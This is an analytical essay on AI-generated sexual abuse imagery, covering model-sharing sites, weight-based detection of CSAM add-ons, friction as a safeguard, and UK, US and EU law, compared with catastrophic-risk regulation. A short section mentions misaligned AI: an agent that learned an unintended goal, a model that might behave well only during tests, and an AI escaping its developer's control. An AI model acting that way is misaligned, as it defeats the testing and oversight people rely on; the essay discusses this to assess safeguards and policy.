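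Search counts are a rough guide to abuse. They cover all sexual content, much of which may show nobody real or show adults who agreed to it. Searches also include posts that only mention a model, and they miss anything people make and keep private. Popularity distorts the counts too, since the leading model family also produced 91 percent of the non-sexual videos on Civitai. Its overrepresentation in sexual content is clearer on Reddit, where its share was 40 percent on the sexual forums and 16 percent on the ordinary ones.

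The method also gave no warning that people would misuse Grok. In November 2025, Grok's video generator made up a smaller share of results on sexual forums than on ordinary ones, but a month later people were using Grok's image editor to undress strangers in photos.

The counts still support the narrower claim that a few developers' decisions affect a large part of this material. Those developers disclose very little. Only two of the ten said they had filtered sexual content from their training data, one in a single sentence of a report and the other in an email. None mentioned testing what its model could do after harmful fine-tuning or described a staged release, in which a company first offers a model as a hosted service, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later.

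Kamachee and colleagues do not want to prohibit open-weight models. Open models benefit research, privacy and neglected languages. They also prevent a few companies from holding all the power over AI, which should matter to anyone who fears a permanent concentration of power. A ban would not remove the models that people have already downloaded, and a long staged release may be too expensive for a university. Some adults also use open models to make sexual images of themselves or of consenting partners. These are good arguments against a general ban, but they do not justify making no serious attempt to prevent abuse when publishing a powerful image model trained on pornography.

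### Model-sharing sites

Wang and colleagues found 23,947 harmful image models on eight model-sharing sites, counting different versions and copies separately. The most popular model had more than 19 million downloads. Their definition of "harmful" covers anything the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict, including lawful pornography and copyright infringement. A smaller number were plainly dangerous, with 1,105 advertised for sexual content involving minors and 935 for imitating real people.

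Copies make removal difficult. About 41 percent of the models were mirrored from one site to another, and an archive still offered 997 that Civitai had taken down. These made up 12 percent of the archive's harmful models. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the models Civitai removed disappeared for good, so these figures do not show how often removal fails.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people, after new laws and pressure from payment companies. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Medeiros and colleagues nevertheless cite the ban as evidence that hosting sites can act effectively. The re-uploads do not contradict this, because a ban can make models hard for casual users to find even if committed users know where the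 copies are.

Sites would do better to catch abusive models before anyone downloads them. Most of these models are small add-on files that adjust a general model, for instance to depict a particular person. According to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), sites typically moderate these files by checking descriptions, tags, user reports and the images the files produce. But makers can write misleading descriptions, and a site cannot lawfully generate CSAM to test whether a file can produce it.

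Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a test that avoids this problem:

1. The site attaches the add-on to the general model it was built for.
2. It feeds the model random noise instead of a written request.
3. It records the activity inside the model and stops before any picture appears.
4. It averages the recordings from many samples of noise, and a classifier compares the result with those of add-ons already known to be harmful or harmless.

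The test reliably separated harmful add-ons from harmless ones, including some CSAM add-ons held by authorised organisations. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a method that needs even less computation, because it analyses the file without running the model. The test by Suriyakumar and colleagues looks for add-ons trained directly on abusive material, but models can also acquire the ability to produce such material in other ways. Sites also cannot screen files that nobody uploads to them, and IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum in December 2025.

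### Payment companies, app stores and other services

Ding and colleagues list 11 kinds of technology that support fabricated intimate images. They compare current efforts to whack-a-mole, because when one app or website disappears, another takes its place.

Investigators have found more than 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, which makes the stores an obvious place to start adding safeguards. Mai and colleagues point out that these apps use the same editing operations as ordinary photo software. An app's description may not reveal what it will do, so a store has to test it.

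Pressure from payment companies contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people, but the site began taking cryptocurrency after its card processor withdrew. Sites themselves can also stop rewarding abuse. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Civitai let users post paid "bounties" for particular kinds of AI-generated content.

The best-known site for deepfake pornography closed in May 2025 after a company cut off an essential service. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill against sharing such images a week earlier, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the two events together. They used activity in the other pornography sections of three other websites to estimate how many deepfake posts each site would have had without these events. The actual numbers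 were higher, by about 3,294 posts a week on one site, 737 on another and 103 on the third. They conclude that the activity mostly moved elsewhere.

Users who moved from the closed site can explain only part of this growth. That site had 48,734 posts over its seven years, or an average of

48,734 ÷ (7 × 52) ≈ 134 posts a week

The second website alone gained more than five times as many, and its growth began before either event. Better AI tools probably account for much of the rise, and activity in other kinds of pornography would not reflect their effect. The study is good evidence that this abuse kept growing after the closure, but it cannot show how much abuse there would have been if the site had stayed open.

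### Friction

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can greatly reduce abuse without preventing it completely, because each obstacle makes some people give up. They think safeguards are still useful after one capable model becomes freely available. Their main comparison is with online piracy, which never disappeared, although one study found that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent.

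The comparison is imperfect, since a frustrated film pirate can buy a ticket, while a boy who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no legal alternative. But friction may work especially well on him, because he has little skill and may only be curious. Suppose that safeguards add three obstacles, and that half of curious pupils give up at each one, compared with 5 percent of committed offenders. Out of 1,000 people in each group, the number who succeed is

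Pupils: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 125

Committed offenders: 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 857

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show how friction could protect many schoolgirls while barely reducing the number of committed offenders on a forum.

Skilled offenders can make this abuse easier for everyone else. On one of the websites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, 86 percent of a sample of opening posts asked other users to make a fabricated sexual image, mostly of private people such as classmates, colleagues and wives. Medeiros and colleagues found that users who taught or helped others were linked to 56 percent of the cases in which a forum member started making such images. Taking down tutorials and banning these helpers might therefore prevent more abuse than adding another filter.

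### Safeguards that also work against catastrophe

Friction is much less useful when a single success would be a disaster. Turning away 875 of 1,000 pupils prevents most of the harm they would have done, but if 1,000 people wanted to start a pandemic, turning away the same number would still leave 125. Developers can use many of the same methods against biological weapons, but the methods have to be far more reliable.

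Filtering seems to work better for hazardous biology than for abuse images. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models from scratch. Their software flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and in one version a classifier restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, and the models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

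Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of dangerous biology, and the effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier methods had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They also tested only fairly small models, using multiple-choice questions on harmless but related biology.

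The difference probably comes from what each filter has to remove. Hazardous biology consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and replacing them takes expertise. One set of research documents and test questions on harmless stand-in topics cost more than $200,000 to make. An image model can make an abusive picture by combining common subjects such as faces, children and bodies, so a filter has to remove much more and still misses some of it. Open-weight models may therefore be easier to safeguard against use for biological weapons than against use for nudification.

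Neither kind of filtering removes a model's behavioural tendencies. The filtered language models could still use dangerous information they were given, because filtering had removed the knowledge but not the tendency to help. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for behavioural tendencies.

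A misaligned AI's goals are a tendency of this kind. In the coin experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, the agent learned to go to one spot because the coin had always been there during training. That goal wasn't in any document, so a filter could not have removed it. A filter against abuse images does nothing about an AI with goals of its own. A filter against hazardous biology might make such an AI less dangerous, but an AI clever enough to threaten humanity could probably look up the missing facts or work them out.

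| Safeguard | Against catastrophic misuse | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Useful if it removes dangerous knowledge | Does not change the AI's goals |
| Training to refuse | Useful on hosted services | Unreliable, because the AI might behave well only during tests |
| Checking requests and outputs | Useful on hosted services | Little use for requests, but monitoring the AI's actions could help |
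| Hash matching | Almost no use | No use |
| Bans and reports | Useful once a company has spotted a suspect | No use |
| Keeping weights private | Useful if the company can prevent theft | Lets the company shut the system down, unless it has escaped |
| Pressure on sites, app stores and payment companies | Limited use | No use |

Methods for examining a model without running it normally may have the most to offer against both dangers. A site that screens for CSAM add-ons and a laboratory that looks for hidden goals both want to predict a model's harmful behavior without letting it happen. But Suriyakumar and colleagues could train their classifier on real harmful add-ons. A laboratory can create examples by planting hidden goals in models, but it cannot be sure that a goal that developed by accident would look the same inside.

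## Laws on AI-enabled abuse and laws on catastrophic risk

Companies often add safeguards only after a law, a payment company or a public scandal forces them to. Laws on AI-enabled abuse mostly punish people who make or share abusive images and require websites to remove them, while laws on catastrophic risk mostly require a few large developers to check a model for dangers before releasing it.

### Five acts a law can forbid

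Mai and colleagues distinguish five acts that a law on abuse imagery can forbid: making an image, possessing it, sharing it, supplying a tool for making it, and supplying instructions. The table compares the criminal law of England and Wales with US federal law.

| Act | Children: England and Wales | Children: US federal | Adults: England and Wales | Adults: US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | Crime | Crime | Crime | No |
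| Possessing it | Crime | Partly | No | No |
| Sharing it | Crime | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Supplying a tool | Passed in 2026 | No | Crime | No |
| Supplying instructions | Crime, with AI guidance added in 2026 | No | No | No |

English and US law differ most when the person depicted is an adult. A man who uses AI to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image without her consent commits a crime in England as soon as he makes the image. In the United States, he breaks no federal law on intimate images until he shares it or threatens to, though some states also criminalize making it.

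A law against possessing images might also apply to the models that make them. Guidance in both countries treats data that can be converted into an image as an image, so abuse material in a zip file still counts. But a model's weights do not store pictures as separate files. In one experiment that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers found near copies of only 109 of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, or about 0.03 percent. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove that a model contains a particular illegal picture, which is a good reason to have separate offences for tools.

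### New offences in England and Wales

Realistic AI images of child abuse were illegal in England before anyone could generate them easily, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs" as well as photographs. A 2009 law covers cartoons and other unrealistic images.

The law on fake images of adults was less ready. Sharing one without consent was already a crime, and in 2025 Parliament created an offence of making one or asking someone else to. But the government had not yet brought that offence into force when X users began using Grok to undress women in photos. It signed the order, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, on 15 January, during the scandal, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

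The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, created an offence of making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence was among the provisions that took effect on 29 June, while others did not take effect that day, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Home Office published police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in mid-October.

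The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, supply or possess a tool made for generating CSAM. Another section extends the existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to guidance on making such images. Mai and colleagues are right to include both in their account of what Parliament has forbidden, but neither was yet in force in late August 2026, so prosecutors could not use them.

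Both tool offences apply to British citizens and companies acting abroad, and a director who consents to a company's offence is also guilty. The offences will be harder to enforce against a foreign seller with no people or money in Britain.

Websites that store users' files have a defence if they did not know a file was an illegal tool and removed it promptly once they found out. This is fair to a site that hosts millions of files, but it could reward a site that avoids checking them. The Online Safety Act partly corrects this by requiring platforms to take proportionate steps against illegal content. In November 2026 the government announced further duties in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), including a duty to remove users who share CSAM.

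### Free speech and images of no real child

American law treats a sexual image of a real child differently from one of a child who does not exist. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images that appeared to show a child. It reasoned that earlier rulings had allowed bans on child pornography to protect the children used to make it, and no children were used to make these images. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images, meaning those that are sexual and patently offensive by community standards and have no serious value.

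A federal appeals court applied *Ashcroft* to generative AI on 25 August 2026. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors accuse Anderegg, a software engineer, of using Stability AI's image model to produce hundreds of obscene images of children and sending some to a minor. The prosecutors concede that the images show no real child. The trial judge had dismissed the charge of possessing them, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects a person's right to keep obscene material at home.

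The government argued that such images could help offenders groom children, encourage abuse, sustain the market for real material and make it harder for police to identify real victims. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002 and that only the Supreme Court could reconsider them. The ruling relied on that precedent and not on new evidence about the images' effects, so it does not show that the images are harmless.

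Some of the Supreme Court's reasoning from 2002 looks weaker now. The Court suggested that if synthetic images were indistinguishable from real ones, they would replace real ones on the market, because few pornographers would risk prison by abusing a child. Synthetic images have since become nearly indistinguishable, and the IWF has seen no sign that they are replacing real ones. The claim that synthetic images waste investigators' time is also stronger than when computers could rarely produce a convincing fake. The evidence that these images lead viewers to abuse children is still inconclusive.

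The ruling is narrow. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor all stand. For now, Anderegg may have had a right to keep the images at home, but he can still go to prison for making them there. The ruling also does not protect nudified pictures of schoolgirls, because *Ashcroft* left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of real children.

The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states, Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. One of the appeals judges wrote separately that courts would benefit from new guidance from the Supreme Court, Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports. In Ohio, a trial judge rejected a similar free-speech argument, and a jury convicted the defendant of possessing both AI-generated and other abuse images, according to the US Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. The argument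 would fail in Britain because the UK has no real counterpart to the constitutional rules the American judges had to follow, according to Gullon-Scott's *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (2026).

Another argument for protecting home possession is privacy, since enforcing a ban could mean searching homes or scanning private files. But police found Anderegg because Instagram's owner reported images he had allegedly sent to a minor. A ban on possession can be useful once police have lawfully seized a computer, without giving them a reason to search other people's computers.

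Scanning messages is a harder case because a company has to check many innocent people's messages to find a few offenders. A temporary exemption from EU privacy law allowed companies to scan voluntarily, but it lapsed in April 2026, and the IWF called for its return. Hash matching intrudes less than having software interpret every conversation, but it misses new images.

### The 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty covers most websites and apps that host users' content, and each violation carries a penalty of $53,088.

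The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) advises platforms to give each request a tracking number, and it runs a website where victims can report platforms that ignore their requests.

Britain adopted its own 48-hour rule in June 2026. It is stricter about copies, since platforms must also remove images that are "substantially the same", which should include cropped or resized versions. But platforms have more freedom to refuse doubtful requests, and may do so if they consider that the image is not intimate or that the person complaining is neither its subject nor the subject's representative.

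One objection is that people will use removal requests to suppress lawful speech. Feiner warns in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that the American law could be "a gift to government censors". President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself.

The worry has a sound economic basis. Suppose a platform loses $50 in goodwill when it deletes a lawful post, and $53,088 when it wrongly leaves up an illegal one. If p is the chance that a request is valid, deleting is the cheaper choice when

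53,088p > 50 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 0.1 percent. A platform that cared only about money would delete nearly everything. If the FTC punished just one violation in 100, the threshold would rise to about 9 percent, which is still low.

Supporters of the law can reply that a wrongly deleted post can be restored, while a nude picture that spreads for a week cannot be deleted from every phone. This justifies a short deadline, but the law should still address false requests. Penalizing people who knowingly make them and restoring lawful posts quickly would help without slowing down honest victims. Even 48 hours may be too long for a schoolgirl, because all her classmates can see the picture in an afternoon.

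### Deciding which tools are illegal

Several US states have gone further than Congress by passing laws against the tools themselves. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, says AI poses problems that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws on exploitative material. The states use different tests for which tools their laws cover, and the choice of test matters most for software that also has innocent uses.

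| Law | What makes a tool illegal | A general photo editor that many people use for nudification |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Its developer's sole intent is to produce abuse material | Probably legal |
| Tennessee | Someone designed it to produce CSAM | Probably legal |
| Minnesota | It lets users nudify an identifiable person without substantial skill | Probably illegal |
| England and Wales (adult images) | A reasonable person would consider that its maker or supplier meant it for fake intimate images | Depends on the circumstances, including its safeguards |

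The last column interprets the legal tests rather than reporting court decisions. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in either country under the new laws on abuse generators.

The Texas test protects ordinary software developers, but the seller of a nudification app could add a cartoon filter and say that abuse was not the app's sole purpose. Minnesota's test avoids this problem because it depends on what the tool does. It would probably also have covered Grok, which was not built solely for nudification. But under Minnesota's test, an honest company could break the law because a user found a way round its safeguards.

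Under English law, the test for nudification tools depends on what a reasonable person would think, and the accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. Mai and colleagues describe the English approach as based on intent, which is too simple for these tools. The English test seems the best of the four because it allows general software but gives its makers a reason to add safeguards, though courts still have to decide which steps are reasonable.

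None of the tests is easy to apply to a tool made of several parts. An offender might combine a general image editor with an add-on file trained on images of one woman's face. Neither part is necessarily an abuse generator on its own, and the offender may have assembled the tool at home.

The EU's ban on nudification tools, an amendment to the AI Act (its main law on artificial intelligence), is days old and has no results yet. Britain's police guidance is less than two months old, and the FTC's powers about six months. Better evidence would include how many removal requests platforms meet on time, how many they wrongly grant, and whether sellers of these tools stop selling them or move abroad.

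### When testing is a crime

If a company tests whether its model can produce CSAM by prompting it to do so, and the model succeeds, the company has made illegal material. Mai and colleagues warn that results from tests with harmless substitutes, such as pictures of children wearing glasses, may not apply to real abuse material, because models may represent it differently and offenders may adapt the models in other ways.

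Neither US federal law nor any state's law exempts approved testers, but Britain has started to create an exemption. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government authorise organisations to test whether a model can make CSAM or fake intimate images, and gives them a defence if the testing would otherwise be a crime. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw its permission.

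The government has had the power to create this defence since 29 June 2026, but the defence will not protect anybody until the government makes detailed regulations and authorises particular testers. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work for the government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November that the defence was not yet operational.

A test that produced a new image of a real victim would abuse her again, and the images could leak or traumatise staff. Testers should therefore use methods that stop before an image appears whenever these work, and the defence should cover only tests for which they don't. The defence will also be of limited help to a company whose engineers run the test in California, where American law applies.

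Testing for catastrophic risk is often legally easier than testing for abuse. A developer can usually ask a model difficult questions about viruses without committing a crime, because a dangerous answer, unlike an abuse image, is not illegal in itself. Developers may therefore know more about how their models could help a terrorist than about how they could help a child abuser.

### Laws aimed at catastrophe

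California's SB 53 defines catastrophe with numbers. A "catastrophic risk" under this law, which took effect in January 2026, is a foreseeable and material risk that a powerful AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
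- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. But the law does not let California block a dangerous release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for these larger developers.

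The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which developers can follow to comply, lists four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among further risks to consider, so European law allows for the possibility that many separate cases of abuse add up to a systemic risk.

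In practice this may protect few victims. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the open-weight image generators that offenders adapt have typically taken far less. Although training compute is a reasonable sign that a model might help someone make a weapon, models trained with much less of it can turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

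The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises, and a company that breaks one may face no penalty. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, it will be hard to tell what the auditors must check.

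The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. The bill has not become law. It would at least apply before a disaster, as any law to prevent extinction must. Reason objects that the list of traits is broad enough to make today's AI illegal. If so, the bill would sacrifice large benefits even if superintelligence were far away. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

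### A million cases of image abuse

Suppose people use AI to make fake nude images of a million women and girls, in a million separate cases, and nobody dies. Even if a court accepted that every victim had suffered a serious injury, the largest incident would have one victim:

Total harm: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = 1,000,000 injuries

Largest single incident: 1 injury

SB 53's threshold applies only to the second number, so a chemical attack that killed 51 people would exceed the limit of 50, but the million cases would not. The Grok episode would not qualify because editing a photograph at a user's request is not one of the three kinds of conduct on the law's list. This is true even if the episode counts as one incident, which a lawyer might argue because one product caused it in a few weeks. Fraud would not qualify either. Americans told the FBI they lost $893 million in AI-related crimes in 2025,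 which is below the law's $1 billion threshold even if we count the more than 22,000 complaints as one incident.

There is a good argument for keeping the two kinds of harm in separate laws. Police and courts know how to deal with an offender and a victim, while an office that monitors catastrophic risk needs experts in weapons and computer security. If every abusive image counted as a reportable safety incident, Grok would have generated more than 160,000 reports a day even by the lowest estimate, and officials could easily have missed one about a model that was escaping control.

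But this arrangement works only if the laws on abuse are adequate. US federal law can punish someone who publishes a fake nude picture and make a website delete it, but it does not require developers to check beforehand whether their models will produce such pictures. SB 53 does impose a similar duty for catastrophic risks. So the threshold of 50 deaths is defensible, but the lack of an equivalent duty for image abuse is a gap. Lawmakers could fill it with a separate rule for image and video models, based on what the models can do and how many people use them rather than how much computing power was used to train them. Developers would also need a lawful way to test for CSAM, since complying with the rule would otherwise require them to commit a crime.

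The single-incident rule can also miss existential risks that build up gradually. People could slowly hand over so many decisions to AI that they could never take them back, and no single incident might cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The accumulative collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would eventually kill far more than 50 people, but each of the smaller harms leading to it could stay below the threshold.
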